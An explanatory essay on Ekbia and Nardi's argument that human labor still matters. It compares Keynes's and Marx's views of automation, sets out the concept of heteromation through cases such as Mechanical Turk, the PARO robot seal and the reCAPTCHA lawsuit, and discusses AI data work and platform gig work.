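# Ekbia and Nardi's "Keynes's Grandchildren and Marx's Gig Workers": the argument that human labor still matters

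## What Keynes and Marx expected machines to do to work

*Keynes's grandchildren and Marx's gig workers: Why human labour still matters* is an article about automation, work and economic value by Hamid Ekbia, a scholar of informatics, and Bonnie Nardi, an anthropologist who studies how people use technology. It appeared in December 2019 in the *International Labour Review* (volume 158, number 4, pages 653–676), the journal of the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work. Automation means transferring a task from people to a machine that performs it largely without them.

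In their abstract, Ekbia and Nardi start from the present anxiety that human labor is becoming irrelevant and human beings superfluous. They trace it to recurring ideas about technology, work and value that Karl Marx and John Maynard Keynes also dealt with. They then point to "hidden forms of value creation" in the current economy and blind spots in the older debate, and imagine several possible futures. This account relies on the abstract, which lists neither the blind spots nor the futures, and on their related writings. Those writings center on heteromation, their term for computer-mediated arrangements that draw economic value from free or cheap human labor on which the system depends.

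### Keynes's forecast

Keynes, the British economist who later gave governments their main argument for managing demand, wrote *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* for a public frightened by the slump. He first tried it out in 1928 as a talk to small societies, one of them at a boys' school, and published it in two installments in October 1930.

The essay opens with a long stretch of history in which very little improved. In the four thousand years before 1700, Keynes reckoned, the best periods were at most twice as comfortable as the others, because important inventions were rare and capital failed to accumulate. Then compound interest took hold. Keynes's illustration was the £40,000 that Queen Elizabeth I invested out of Francis Drake's Spanish plunder of 1580: at 3¼ percent a year it would have grown to roughly the £4 billion that Britain held abroad in 1930. (Compounding at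 exactly that rate gives about £2.9 billion, so Keynes was rounding generously.)

Keynes projected the same process forward. Capital growing at 2 percent a year would multiply about sevenfold in a century, and technical efficiency was rising by more than 1 percent a year. He therefore predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. Compounded over a century, a fourfold rise requires growth of only about 1.4 percent a year, and an eightfold rise about 2.1 percent.

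Keynes popularized the term "technological unemployment" for the job loss that such progress causes when people find ways of saving labor faster than they find new uses for it. He thought that farming, mining and manufacturing might soon need only a quarter of the accustomed human effort, but he called the resulting unemployment a "temporary phase of maladjustment." Bibow (2024), in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren—90 Years Later*, points out that Keynes did not investigate how people find new uses for labor. His long-run answer was that people would want less work and would share out what remained, rather than that new jobs would always turn up.

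Keynes's answer depends on a distinction between absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbors have, and relative needs, which they feel only because satisfying them brings superiority over others. He thought relative needs might have no limit, but that absolute needs could be met, and that people would then turn their energies elsewhere. If there were no major wars and no great increase in population, he expected that the struggle for subsistence could be over, or nearly so, within a century. People would still want some work to feel content, but he thought "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week" would satisfy most of them.

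The problem of leisure would remain, and Keynes called it mankind's "permanent problem." He viewed it with some dread, because evolution had fitted people for striving, and the idle rich of 1930, whom he regarded as an advance party for everyone else, had mostly failed to live well without work.

Commentators usually treat Keynes's fifteen-hour week as a forecast for 2030. Bibow doubts that Keynes meant it so exactly, since Keynes wrote that the urge to work would last "for many ages to come" and described a gradual change that would reach ever larger groups of people. That seems a fair reading of the essay. On this reading, missing the date counts less against Keynes, but his prediction that people would work less can still be tested.

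### How the forecast fared

Keynes forecast output well. In *The 15-Hour Week*, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2021) compared the forecast with British data and put real output per person in 2011 at 5.15 times its 1931 level. That is growth of almost 2.1 percent a year, near the top of Keynes's range, with nineteen years of the forecast period left.

Hours of work fell far less than Keynes expected. British men averaged about 2,500 hours of paid work in 1931 and 1,840 in 2011, while a fifteen-hour week comes to 780 hours a year. Keynes had been extrapolating a real trend. Workers in rich countries now work about half as many hours a year as workers did in the late nineteenth century, according to Our World in Data's *Working hours in wealthy countries have been reduced by half*. But in some countries the decline later slowed almost to nothing. The average American worker worked 1,882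 hours in 1985 and 1,822 in 2016, according to OECD figures reproduced in *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), a table from the Japanese labor research institute JILPT. The German average fell from 1,666 to 1,396 over the same years.

Those are averages per worker, and more people now work. In *Global Working Hours* (2025), the economists Amory Gethin and Emmanuel Saez found that in many countries women's rising employment exactly offset the fall in men's hours, so total hours per adult aged 20 to 59 stayed stable over the long run.

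Crafts also measured leisure over a whole life, which makes Keynes's prediction look much more accurate. A 20-year-old British man could expect 4.7 years of retirement in 1931 and 16.4 in 2011, and his expected lifetime outside paid work rose by 58 percent. Crafts estimated that Keynes would have predicted a rise of 53 percent, assuming a fifteen-hour week, retirement at 65 and only the gains in life expectancy that demographers of the 1930s foresaw. A good deal of the predicted leisure therefore arrived, but at the end of life. Crafts offers this as one reason the working week stayed long, because people have to earn and save for those extra years while they are still working.

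Benjamin Friedman, a Harvard economist, gave a different explanation in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (2015). Average output per person rose much as Keynes had projected, but inequality widened and median family income grew much more slowly, so most workers had far less to trade for free time than the average implies. Keynes wrote little in the 1930 essay about who would receive the gains, although Morgan (2025), in *Keynes's Vision of Inequality*, disputes the broader charge that he ignored distribution and finds the subject throughout his other work.

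Friedman's account probably explains part of the shortfall, but it fits poorly with the working hours of the people who did best. In time diaries reported by Crafts, highly educated British men did 332 minutes of paid work a day in 2014, up from 320 in 1974, while the least educated went from 356 down to 318. If a lack of income were the whole obstacle, the highly educated men should have cut their hours. Their behavior fits better with an argument by the economists Gary Becker and Luis Rayo, described in a review on Econlib. A higher hourly wage lets people buy more leisure, as Keynes assumed, but it also increases the pay they lose by taking an hour off, and the second effect can cancel the first.

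Another explanation is that people went on wanting more things. In this view, Keynes underestimated relative needs, which advertising and competition for status kept increasing. Bibow adds that leisure has become a large industry, so free time now costs money.

None of these explains well why Germans and Americans, with similar productivity and many of the same goods to buy, work such different hours. Gethin and Saez (2026), in *How Much Does the World Work*, attribute the organization of work to cultural and social choices that governments write into labor law, taxes, education and pensions. The World Inequality Database (2025) estimates that yearly hours worldwide have fallen by 34 percent over two centuries, and credits unions and working-class parties with much of the decline. On this evidence, better machines make shorter hours possible, but people still have to fight for them. Marx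 had built a theory around that struggle sixty years before Keynes's essay.

### Marx on machines and wages

Marx began by asking where profit comes from. In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), he defended a version of the labor theory of value, according to which the value of commodities comes from the human labor needed to produce them. He measured that labor by the time the work takes with ordinary skill and equipment. Most economists have since rejected the theory, but Marx's account of automation follows from it.

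An employer also buys a worker's capacity to labor, and its value is the labor needed to produce what the worker lives on. In one of Marx's examples, a worker on a twelve-hour day needs ten hours to produce the equivalent of a day's wages. In the other two hours, the worker produces surplus value, which is the value beyond the worker's pay that the employer keeps.

Owners can enlarge this surplus by lengthening the working day. When laws and organized workers prevent that, owners can instead shorten the part of the day that covers wages. If food and clothing become cheaper to make, nine hours of work may cover wages that used to take ten, and the owner gains an hour without lengthening the day. Spencer (2023), in *Marx, Keynes and the future of working time*, writes that in Marx's historical account, limits on the working day pushed employers toward machinery.

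Marx argued that owners buy machines because of competition, not to lower the price of bread. Suppose an article normally sells for twelve pence, and one manufacturer adopts a method that doubles the day's output and lowers the value of each article to nine pence. That manufacturer can charge ten, undercutting every rival and still making an extra penny on each piece. Once the rivals adopt the method too, the price drops to nine and the advantage disappears, so each owner has to keep looking for the next improvement.

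In Marx's theory, a machine only passes on the value that went into making it, and new value comes from living labor alone, so owners as a class depend on the workers each of them is trying to do without. The theory also implies that an owner has reason to install a machine only if it costs less than the wages it replaces, so work may stay manual where labor is cheap enough. Marx noted that women in England still sometimes hauled canal boats in place of horses because it cost so little to keep a destitute woman. Spencer (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI in *Work time reduction*, noting that people still wash cars and pick fruit by hand although machines exist for both jobs. If AI puts people out of work and wages fall, Spencer argues, some employers may prefer hiring to automating.

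Machines also produced what Marx called the industrial reserve army, the unemployed and partly employed people whom owners hire in good years and dismiss in bad ones. This holds down everyone else's pay, because workers know that others want their jobs. Workers also accept longer hours, which leaves even fewer jobs for the unemployed. Keynes regarded technological unemployment as a temporary failure to adjust, while Marx saw it as a normal part of the system that benefited employers.

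Marx did not expect machinery to gather all work into the factory. *Capital* describes a shirt factory in Londonderry that employed 1,000 people on site and 9,000 in their own homes across the countryside. Marx wrote that capital set such home workers in motion by "invisible threads." They had the most irregular employment and the worst pay, and they were hard to organize because they rarely met.

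Employers usually paid them by the piece. In his chapter on piece wages, Marx argued that this is really a form of time wage, since employers set the rate from what an average worker can finish in a day and cut it when output per hour rises. Piece wages greatly benefit employers, who can refuse to pay for poor work and need fewer supervisors, because anyone who wants more money must work faster or longer. They also allow middlemen to live on the difference between what the employer pays and what the worker receives.

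The piecework Marx described clearly resembles gig work, which is paid by the task and arranged through a digital platform, usually without an employee's protections. But the phrase "Marx's gig workers" is Ekbia and Nardi's. Marx, who died in 1883, wrote about weaving, sewing and similar trades, where no software assigned jobs or rated workers.

In the *Grundrisse*, notebooks he wrote in 1857 and 1858 and never published, Marx instead imagined production so dependent on science and machinery that the worker would stand beside it as a "watchman and regulator." Labor time would then no longer be a sensible measure of wealth. Marx saw a contradiction in this, because owners would keep cutting the labor each product needs while still measuring their wealth in labor. Under a different system, the hours saved could become free time in which everyone developed their abilities. The passage is hard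 to reconcile with *Capital*, in which living labor remains the only source of new value. It also makes it harder to cite Marx for the lasting importance of human labor, since he came close here to describing a decline in that importance.

### Where they agreed and where they parted

In those notebooks Marx sounds a little like Keynes, and Spencer argues that the two were closer on working time than their politics suggest. Both thought a good society would use technology to shorten hours, valued free time for the creative activity it allows, and expected capitalism to give way eventually to something better. Their views on power also overlap somewhat. Marx said openly that workers would have to fight for shorter hours, while Keynes left the point mostly implicit. But Keynes wanted full employment, which Spencer interprets as giving workers the bargaining strength to demand time off. In a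 1945 letter to the poet T. S. Eliot, Keynes called less work "the ultimate solution" to unemployment and suggested a 35-hour week for the United States.

Keynes and Marx disagreed about how machines would lead to shorter working hours. Keynes trusted growth under capitalism, with an educated elite in charge, and dismissed *Capital* as an "obsolete textbook." Marx expected a working-class revolution and thought that under capitalism employers would always try to turn the time machines saved into more surplus value. The rich countries have not had the kind of revolution Marx predicted, and growth since 1930 has not brought their working hours anywhere near the fifteen a week Keynes expected.

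They also disagreed about what work is. Keynes followed the economists of his day in treating it as a burden people bear for income, so his remedy was less work. Marx thought work was miserable because of who controlled it. He believed that under common ownership people could work fewer hours and find meaning in the work that was left. Spencer sides with Marx and criticizes present-day enthusiasts for a world without work for repeating Keynes's mistake.

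Spencer also faults Keynes for treating all time outside paid employment as leisure and overlooking the drudgery of housework. Neither Keynes nor Marx asked how men and women would divide unpaid work in the future. Crafts's central estimate is that unpaid work at home accounts for about a third of the extra lifetime hours outside paid employment that a young British man could expect by 2011. This estimate rests on an educated guess for 1931.

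## Heteromation: the human labor that automated systems depend on

The usual accounts of machines and leisure leave out housework. They also leave out work that Ekbia and Nardi found in computer systems, where people do jobs that the systems' owners either present as automatic or do not call work at all.

Ekbia and Nardi proposed the word heteromation in a 2014 paper. In the abstract, which appears on the British research institute IFOW's page *Heteromation and its (dis)contents*, they write that automation was meant to keep people out of a system at nearly every point, while newer technologies "push critical tasks to end users as indispensable mediators." People whom automation had driven out were coming back into the system, but without the established ways of being paid.

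In their 2017 book, *Heteromation, and Other Stories of Computing and Capitalism*, Ekbia and Nardi defined heteromation as "the extraction of economic value from low-cost or free labor" in computer networks, as quoted in Clay Spinuzzi's 2020 review, *Reading :: Heteromation*. Their 2014 definition is about who performs the task, and the 2017 definition adds who profits from it. A library catalog that depends on readers to correct its errors would fit the 2014 definition, but it would fit the 2017 definition only if somebody made money from the corrections.

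The book also explains why such systems should be spreading. In Marx's theory, the rate of profit tends to fall as owners replace workers, the only source of new value, with machines. Ekbia and Nardi argue that heteromation helps capitalism counter this by bringing in a great deal of labor for little or no pay. In a later essay, *From Form to Content*, Ekbia and Nardi (2018) went further and wrote that heteromation "seems to verify" Marx's labor theory of value. That seems too strong, because any theory in which wages are a cost predicts that companies will gain from cheap labor, and most of what Ekbia and Nardi observed would stand even if Marx were wrong about value.

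### Five kinds of labor

The book sorts heteromated labor into five kinds, according to platform.coop's summary, *Heteromation, and Other Stories of Computing and Capitalism*. Among them, communicative labor is the posting that fills social media sites. Creative labor includes players' contributions to video games, such as software that extends a game. Organizing labor comes from collaborative groups, including volunteers who collect and process data for scientists.

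Emotional labor is harder to see because it often takes place inside a paid job. In one of the book's examples, banks in Brazil placed "self-service" kiosks in shops far from any branch. Lilly Irani (2021), in a review of the book titled *What is digital labor and how does it change us?*, writes that shopkeepers and internet café workers run these kiosks. They turn customers' requests into the right commands, make repairs and give customers advice on other matters in their lives, but receive no share of the bank's earnings.

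Cognitive labor includes self-service and microwork, work divided into very small paid tasks. The best-known case is Mechanical Turk, a marketplace that Amazon opened in 2005 and named after an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a person hidden inside. Customers posted tasks such as tagging images, transcribing audio and answering surveys. According to Irani, who has studied the site for years, its purpose was to have people do tasks that were easy for them but hard to train computers to do at the time, such as picking out a puppy in a crowd of cats. In their 2017 post *Automation and Heteromation*, Nardi and Ekbia put the workers' earnings at about $2 an hour and noted that many of them needed the money for basic living expenses.

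Mechanical Turk once had more than 500,000 registered workers. In August 2026 Amazon announced that it would permanently close the site on September 30, according to TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years*. Human work that fills a gap in what software can do may therefore last only until software can do it, or until the platform's owner no longer finds the arrangement useful.

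### Why people take part

Krystal Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, describes turning to Mechanical Turk in 2015, when a serious illness required working from home. Amazon's defenders said the site was never meant to provide a full-time living and that workers chose to accept the pay. Kauffman, who relied on it as a full-time job, replies that there was "no meaningful choice."

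Ekbia and Nardi identify other motives besides need. *On the Margins of the Machine* (Ekbia, Nardi and Šabanović, 2015), a paper on robots, lists several. Social media users receive likes and followers, gamers get mental stimulation, people who wear fitness trackers hope to become fitter, and some contributors want to help. Others take part because their job requires it or because social habit makes it hard to refuse. Nardi and Ekbia reduce these motives to two cases, in which people are either "seduced into" heteromated labor or "forced to" do it.

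The rewards can also replace management. In the online game *League of Legends*, players reported one another for bad behavior and judged the reports in a system called the Tribunal, and an algorithm then set the punishment. Customers thus did much of the company's disciplinary work, and they may well have enjoyed it.

Irani cites the media scholar Lisa Nakamura on Black women who report the harassment they receive on Twitter. Their reports help the company moderate its site, but the women are defending themselves, so neither seduction nor force quite describes their situation. Irani thinks such cases complicate the book's claim that people take part for emotional satisfaction.

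### The robot seal

In the 2015 paper, Ekbia and colleagues describe a pattern that they say recurs across computing:

1. An innovation arrives with the promise of automating some activity and easing a human burden.
2. Technical limits keep it from fulfilling the promise.
3. People make up the difference, as users, customers, participants or cheap laborers.
4. Nobody acknowledges or rewards their contribution.

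Their main example is PARO, a robotic baby seal with white fur over sensors that respond to touch, sound and movement. Its inventor, Takanori Shibata, designed it for people with dementia and described it as acting "autonomously." Studies had found that it improved patients' moods and reduced stress.

*Social Shaping of Interactions between Older Adults and the Seal-Like Robot PARO* (Chang, Šabanović and Huber, 2013) provides unusually direct evidence for the second step. The researchers left the robot on a table in the public areas of an American nursing home for an hour at a time, two or three times a week, and watched for three months. About 47 people were present in an average session, more than half of them staff. Around nine looked at PARO, six talked about it and three petted it. Somebody held it only about once in every three or four sessions. Residents, staff and visitors all ignored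 it more often than not.

Some residents could not see or hear well enough to notice PARO in a noisy hallway, and some people took it for a stuffed toy. Others found its behavior confusing. One woman, who had talked to it at length when she first met it, tried to work out what it was looking at and finally asked, "Are you mad at me?"

In the third step, other people intervened. Staff members began to show residents how to pet the robot and to talk about what it was doing. A woman with late-stage dementia and severe hearing loss, who had shown no interest in it, started petting it after one of these demonstrations. Later her family encouraged her to talk to it, and other residents at the table joined in.

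PARO did better in an eight-week group activity, where the same researchers found more physical and verbal interaction, as they reported in *Situated Analysis of Interactions between Cognitively Impaired Older Adults* (2013). But a therapist ran those sessions, asking questions, demonstrating the robot and drawing each participant in. So the better result is also evidence that PARO needs human help. (Šabanović worked on both studies as well as the 2015 paper, so the theory and its best evidence come partly from the same person.)

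The fourth step is much less secure. Care workers earn wages, so the complaint must be that nobody counts the extra work or pays more for it, but the observations did not measure pay. Ekbia and colleagues also report that Shibata helped develop training and certification for caregivers who use PARO, and that a longtime collaborator was writing guidelines for them. That is a form of acknowledgment, even if it brings no money. Caregivers also benefit from the robot. According to Irani's summary, the book describes them using PARO as a respite from the work of engaging with residents.

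Ekbia and colleagues write that nursing-home owners profit from "patients' labor," but the word "labor" seems to add little to a description of a person with dementia stroking a toy seal as therapy.

### What separates it from neighboring ideas

The same paper distinguishes heteromation from mixed autonomy, in which robots do some tasks alone and need a person for others, such as identifying an unclear image. In the authors' view, a heteromated system is never autonomous and always needs people. Their example is the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner whose owners had to clear the floor, block the gaps where it got stuck and rescue it when it became disoriented.

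But a Roomba also steers itself between rescues, which looks a lot like mixed autonomy. The distinction between heteromation and mixed autonomy seems clearer if it depends on whether the maker acknowledges the human labor. Engineers who build a robot with mixed autonomy plan for when it will need help, whereas a company selling an "autonomous" vacuum cleaner leaves the owner to discover the work. Even automation, as the paper defines it, involves machines that only "largely" manage themselves. All three terms therefore describe degrees of dependence on people, and a machine can move from one to another as it improves.

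"Ghost work," a term from a 2019 book by Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri, is narrower than heteromation. Irani uses it for the hidden human labor that powers machine learning, the technique by which software learns from examples. Work on Mechanical Turk fits both terms. A gamer who writes instructions for other players is doing heteromated labor but not ghost work, since the instructions are public and often appear under the gamer's name.

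### Three hard cases

Ekbia and Nardi count a restaurant review written for pleasure as heteromated labor, because unpaid reviews add to a company's income and are the whole basis of Yelp's business. On their account, the writer's enjoyment explains why the labor is unpaid, but it is still labor. The reviewer does get a free guide written by thousands of other people in return. Whether the exchange is fair depends on what the company earns and what the reader saves, which the definition of heteromated labor doesn't address.

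Citizen-science volunteers are a more awkward case. Ekbia and Nardi write that project designers "give the impression that participants volunteer and are not working for free." But the 2017 definition requires that someone extract economic value, and it is unclear who does so if the project belongs to a university and publishes its results. Nardi and Ekbia avoid this problem by referring to value to "companies and organizations," but that makes it hard to distinguish the volunteer from someone who counts birds for a charity with pencil and paper.

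Ekbia and Nardi do not count all low-paid work as heteromated. They cite an average wage of $9.43 an hour for non-managers at Starbucks, or $18,860 for fifty full-time weeks before tips. But they write that jobs in coffee bars, fast food, construction and nursing homes "are not heteromated," although such jobs go "hand in hand" with heteromation as sources of cheap labor. For a job to count, a computer network also has to organize the work or capture its value, which is why they include Uber's drivers.

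Nursing homes are a surprising entry on that list, because PARO's helpers work in them. The two statements are compatible only if heteromation describes an activity and not a job. A care assistant would then do heteromated labor while coaxing a resident to pet the robot, and ordinary badly paid labor for the rest of the shift. This usage is reasonable, but it makes heteromated workers almost impossible to count.

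### The reCAPTCHA lawsuit

A heteromated task that took only a few seconds led to a court case. Websites use reCAPTCHA, a Google program, to check that a visitor is human. In the version at issue, visitors sometimes had to type two distorted words. Google already knew the first, which served as the security test. The second was a word in a scanned page that Google's text-recognition software had failed to read. The program showed this word to several people until their answers agreed, and Google then used the answer in its transcription of the page.

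This matches the first three steps of the pattern almost exactly. Janine Berg (2017) opened a review of the book, *Heteromation, and other stories of computing and capitalism*, with the case of Gabriela Rojas-Lozano, who had typed two such words to open a Gmail account. In January 2015 she sued on behalf of everyone in the same position, alleging that Google was getting free labor without telling people.

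In February 2016, the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed Rojas-Lozano's claims without leave to amend and entered judgment for Google (*Rojas-Lozano v. Google, Inc*, 2016). The judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, did not dispute that Google was "crowd sourcing" the transcription. She held that Google's profit did not mean the plaintiff had lost anything, that no reasonable consumer would expect payment for typing one word, and that the user received a free email account in return. Rojas-Lozano had not alleged that she would have refused to type the word had she known how Google used it. California's main consumer law did not apply either, because reCAPTCHA was neither a "good" nor a "service" under it. In *Google Can Derive Undisclosed Economic Benefits From CAPTCHAs*, the legal scholar Eric Goldman (2016) remarked that this created a third category of dealings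 between companies and customers, outside the usual rules for the marketplace. Yelp reviewers who sued for the minimum wage also lost, after a court found that they were not employees.

The ruling does little to weaken heteromation as an economic claim, because Corley weighed one person's few seconds, while Google's gain came from the combined seconds of a great many people. The ruling does weaken the case for paying individuals. Ekbia and colleagues had already dismissed micropayments to users, partly because they "amount to very little." If each person's share is that small, any remedy would have to be collective, and a suit over one person's lost wages is a poor way to get one.

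According to Google Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions*, terms that took effect on April 2, 2026 allow Google to process reCAPTCHA data from its customers' websites only to provide, maintain and secure the service. Those terms appear to bar Google from also using people's answers to transcribe text.

### Whether one word covers too much

Spinuzzi enjoyed the book but thought its examples, such as scanning one's own groceries, posting on social media and doing tasks on Mechanical Turk, were too different to show a single trend. He also wanted a stronger argument that all of them count as labor. The related term "digital labor" has met the same objection. In *Mission Impossible?*, a review of a 2022 book that tried to define that term precisely, Peter Goodwin concluded that in its extended sense it had no meaning distinct from wider changes in work under capitalism.

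Irani, by contrast, considers the breadth the book's main achievement. Other scholars had studied gaming, consumer reviews and hidden data work separately, under different names. Ekbia and Nardi looked for what these had in common, which led them to cases that most researchers had missed, such as the Brazilian kiosks. Irani also praises them for treating technology as a product of economic and political history, which means that better design alone cannot fix its problems.

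But Irani also regards heteromation as one instance of a wider process that doesn't require computers. Her comparison is with the anthropologist Anna Tsing's study of matsutake mushrooms, which hobbyists gather in burnt forests and expensive shops sell in Japan, while merchants profit from skills and landscapes they did nothing to maintain. If heteromation is the same process, computer networks make it larger and faster, and Ekbia and Nardi's claim to have found a new logic of capitalism looks weaker. The term is useful for asking who does the work and who gets the money, but less useful as a diagnosis because it groups together people in very different situations. A Mechanical Turk worker who cannot pay the rent has a serious problem, while a diner who enjoys writing reviews may not have one.

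Irani's chief criticism is that the book neglects feminist scholarship and scholarship on race. Ekbia and Nardi show that companies treat certain human abilities as free, but they do not ask why only some people's abilities look free. Irani cites Nakamura and Kalindi Vora, who trace this difference to colonialism, slavery and the division of work between men and women. In Irani's account, Mechanical Turk revived an arrangement from the early days of computing, when scientists received the credit and the human "computers" who worked for them were seen as mere translators. The criticism matters for the argument about human labor because a system can depend heavily on people while giving them little power, and heteromation alone does not explain which people those will be.

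## Does automation reorganize labor or remove it?

Finding people at work inside a system sold as automatic does not prove that machines will go on needing them. Ekbia and Nardi argue that human labor still matters, but they make the case across several texts and mostly through examples. The following list is a reconstruction from what they wrote between 2014 and 2018, and they might have put some of it differently:

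1. Automated systems still need human labor.
2. Companies gain by getting that labor cheaply or free.
3. Profit depends on human labor, so capital as a whole cannot do without it.
4. Therefore automation changes the terms on which people work more than it reduces the need for their work.

Evidence can largely settle what systems need and what companies gain. The claim about profit is a general theory of capitalism. The argument depends heavily on it because none of the other claims implies that the need for labor will last.

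### The people who train AI

AI is an obvious test of Ekbia and Nardi's argument, since companies often present it as working by itself. In *Artificial intelligence as heteromation*, Nemer and Sobral (2025) apply their concept to AI and argue that it depends on scattered, badly paid people who label data, moderate content and check facts, in areas ranging from self-driving cars to misinformation. Much of this is data work, the human labeling, rating, writing and checking that developers use to train, test and correct AI systems.

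A typical task in training a language model is to read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Training then pushes the model toward the kind of answer people preferred. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers build these models, describes the people who made these choices for a 2022 study at Anthropic. The researchers hired mostly American workers on Mechanical Turk, choosing the most prolific, and later recruited others through the freelance site Upwork. More than 70 percent had an undergraduate or master's education.

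Other data workers have far less secure positions. According to *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), underpaid platform workers do most of the labor that goes into AI, and technology companies in richer countries typically outsource it to poorer ones. Some work for local firms or call centers, but most find tasks through platforms such as Appen and Clickworker, which treat them as independent "work providers."

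Nobody seems to have a reliable count of these workers. The World Bank has estimated that between 154 million and 435 million people work through online platforms, depending on the method, but that includes programmers and translators. Pay figures also combine different kinds of work. An International Labour Organization (ILO) survey of online platform workers in Latin America and the Caribbean found median earnings of $2.57 an hour and a mean of $5.48, according to Searchlight's *ILO unveils new data on web-based platform work in Latin America* (2025). The mean is more than twice the median, which suggests that a minority earns much more than the rest. The people tagging data are probably not in that minority.

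Developers' needs also change quickly. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed about 500 general annotators and announced a tenfold expansion of its team of specialists in fields such as science and finance. Models now do some of the rating. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in December 2022, a language model compares answers against a list of written principles, and its choices replace human ratings of harmlessness, though people still rated helpfulness. Developers still used human raters in 2025. *Decoding Alignment* quotes Anthropic's account of the data workers who chose between outputs and searched for weaknesses in Claude 3, and reports a similar statement for Claude 4.

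AI developers still needed human labor, but they may not need the same people for long. Pasquinelli (2025) notes in *Vectors for Workers* that Mechanical Turk workers played a large part in making ImageNet, the collection of labeled pictures that researchers used to train early deep-learning systems. Those systems learned to do the tagging that the workers had been paid for. In Pasquinelli's account, AI models both extract small tasks from people and automate them.

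In a passage quoted in Berkman Klein Center's *Artificial intelligence as heteromation* (2025), Nemer and Sobral argue that such labor persists not only because of a gap in the technology but also because of global inequality, platforms that devalue certain kinds of work, and stories about automation that hide the workers. Inequality helps explain why a data worker in Cairo earns so little, and it may delay that worker's replacement, but it cannot explain why the task needs a person. If software can do the job as well for less, the company has no reason to keep paying anyone, however poor.

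How long automation needs human labor probably depends on the kind of work. Developers can reuse a labeled picture, so nobody needs to label it again. Content moderation is ongoing because people keep posting new material, although software can take over part of that work too. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a good answer, as the people who wrote the principles for Constitutional AI did. That need may well be permanent, but a handful of people can meet it, so it would not provide jobs for most of the people who now do data work.

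### Uber and the price of gig work

The claim that companies gain from cheap labor is better supported. Ekbia and Nardi write that Uber provides the algorithms that link a customer to a driver, while the driver provides the car and takes the risks. The company uses a car it did not buy and gives the driver no health insurance, paid vacation or unemployment cover.

The ILO's *Realizing decent work in the platform economy* (2024) counted 1,070 platforms linking workers to clients in 2023, up from 193 in 2010, and found that most platforms classify most of their workers as self-employed. But platform work is still a small part of employment wherever governments have measured it. Official surveys put it at 0.5 percent in Chile and 4 percent in the Philippines, with most other surveyed countries in between.

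Sources disagree about the larger numbers. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) puts the number of people who earn income through labor platforms of all kinds at 435 million. That is the top of the World Bank's range, which the ILO report presents as an estimate for online work alone. WIEGO's *What You Need to Know About the Gig Economy and Platform Workers*, a guide from a network that studies informal employment, cites the ILO as saying that no accurate global estimate exists.

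Platform work is the main source of income for about 30 percent of online gig workers, 84 percent of passenger drivers and 90 percent of delivery workers, according to the ILO. The drivers averaged 67 hours a week and the delivery workers 59, roughly four times the working week that Keynes predicted.

Those hours make earnings hard to interpret. An ILO-commissioned survey of 400 Philippine riders and drivers put their average net earnings at 6,704 pesos a week, compared with about 4,865 at the minimum wage, according to Context.ph (2026). In BusinessWorld's *PHL labor groups dispute ILO findings on riders' earnings*, a union federation objected that the minimum wage assumes an eight-hour day and that the riders may work far longer. At eleven hours a day, the 38 percent difference would vanish. The ILO said the findings were "not final" and should not be cited as definitive, so they are not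 enough to conclude that gig work pays well, or that it always pays less than the alternatives.

On June 12, 2026, the ILO's annual conference adopted the first binding international treaty on platform work, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. Britain and India abstained, and the American representative objected to a prescriptive convention in a fast-changing part of the economy, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ILO adopts historic binding international employment standards for platform workers*. The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) will bind only the countries that ratify it, and it comes into force twelve months after two countries have done so, in June 2027 at the earliest.

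The convention requires governments to classify workers mainly by how they actually work and are paid, whatever a company calls them. This classification matters because the minimum wage guarantee covers only workers in an employment relationship. Governments need only "give consideration" to extending it to the self-employed. Some other protections, such as the right to organize, apply to everyone on a platform. The convention covers data labeling as well as driving, but only when the work is paid, so it excludes the reviewers, gamers and other unpaid contributors whom Ekbia and Nardi count as heteromated workers.

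Better pay could also give companies a reason to replace workers with machines. Pasquinelli writes that employers have historically introduced machines where labor was expensive and resistance strong. If so, low pay is partly what protects gig work from automation, and workers may face a difficult choice between better pay and keeping their work.

Ekbia and Nardi concede that Uber was "planning to dispense with drivers altogether" even though it paid them little. Uber sold its self-driving division in 2020, but in 2025 it began sending some customers in Austin and Atlanta driverless cars operated by Waymo. Evidently, a company can benefit from cheap labor and still replace some of it with machines.

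### Does profit depend on human labor?

Ekbia and Nardi could reply that one company's plans prove little about capitalism as a whole. They cite the philosopher George Caffentzis, who sees a permanent contradiction between capitalists' desire to get rid of demanding workers and their desire to "exploit the largest mass of workers possible."

We can't predict from the contradiction which desire will win. Uber may save money by replacing its drivers whatever happens to profits across the economy, and no single company has a reason to keep a worker for the sake of other companies. Ekbia and Nardi are cautious on this point, writing that it "remains to be seen" whether and for how long the present arrangements can last. To support their bolder remark that heteromation "seems to verify" Marx's theory of value, they would have to show that only labor could have produced the profit.

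Most economists think an extra machine adds to output much as an extra worker does, and that both contribute to profit. Wright's *Why Machines Don't Create Value*, an essay defending Marx, presents this objection to Marx as a thought experiment. Suppose a taxi company hides its driver in a box, so that customers can give directions and pay but can't see who is driving. The company then replaces the driver with a robot that does the same things and costs the same to run. Fares, costs and profits stay the same, so it is hard to see why profit should come from human labor alone.

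Wright finds the usual Marxist answers inadequate. One is that value is by definition a relation between people, but this only restates the theory being questioned in the robot example. Another is that people can strike. This shows that production stops without workers, but not that they alone create the profit, since production also stops when a machine breaks down. A third is that humans built the robot, but they used earlier machines to build it. Wright also accepts that an economist could measure costs in oil or corn as easily as in hours of labor.

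Wright answers that Marx's theory explains changes in profit, not its level at a given moment. In any kind of production, human workers can work harder or find a better way of working. If demand for home-delivered meals rises, taxi drivers may notice and start carrying food between passengers, while robots continue as before. He says that machines have "particular causal powers" and humans have universal ones.

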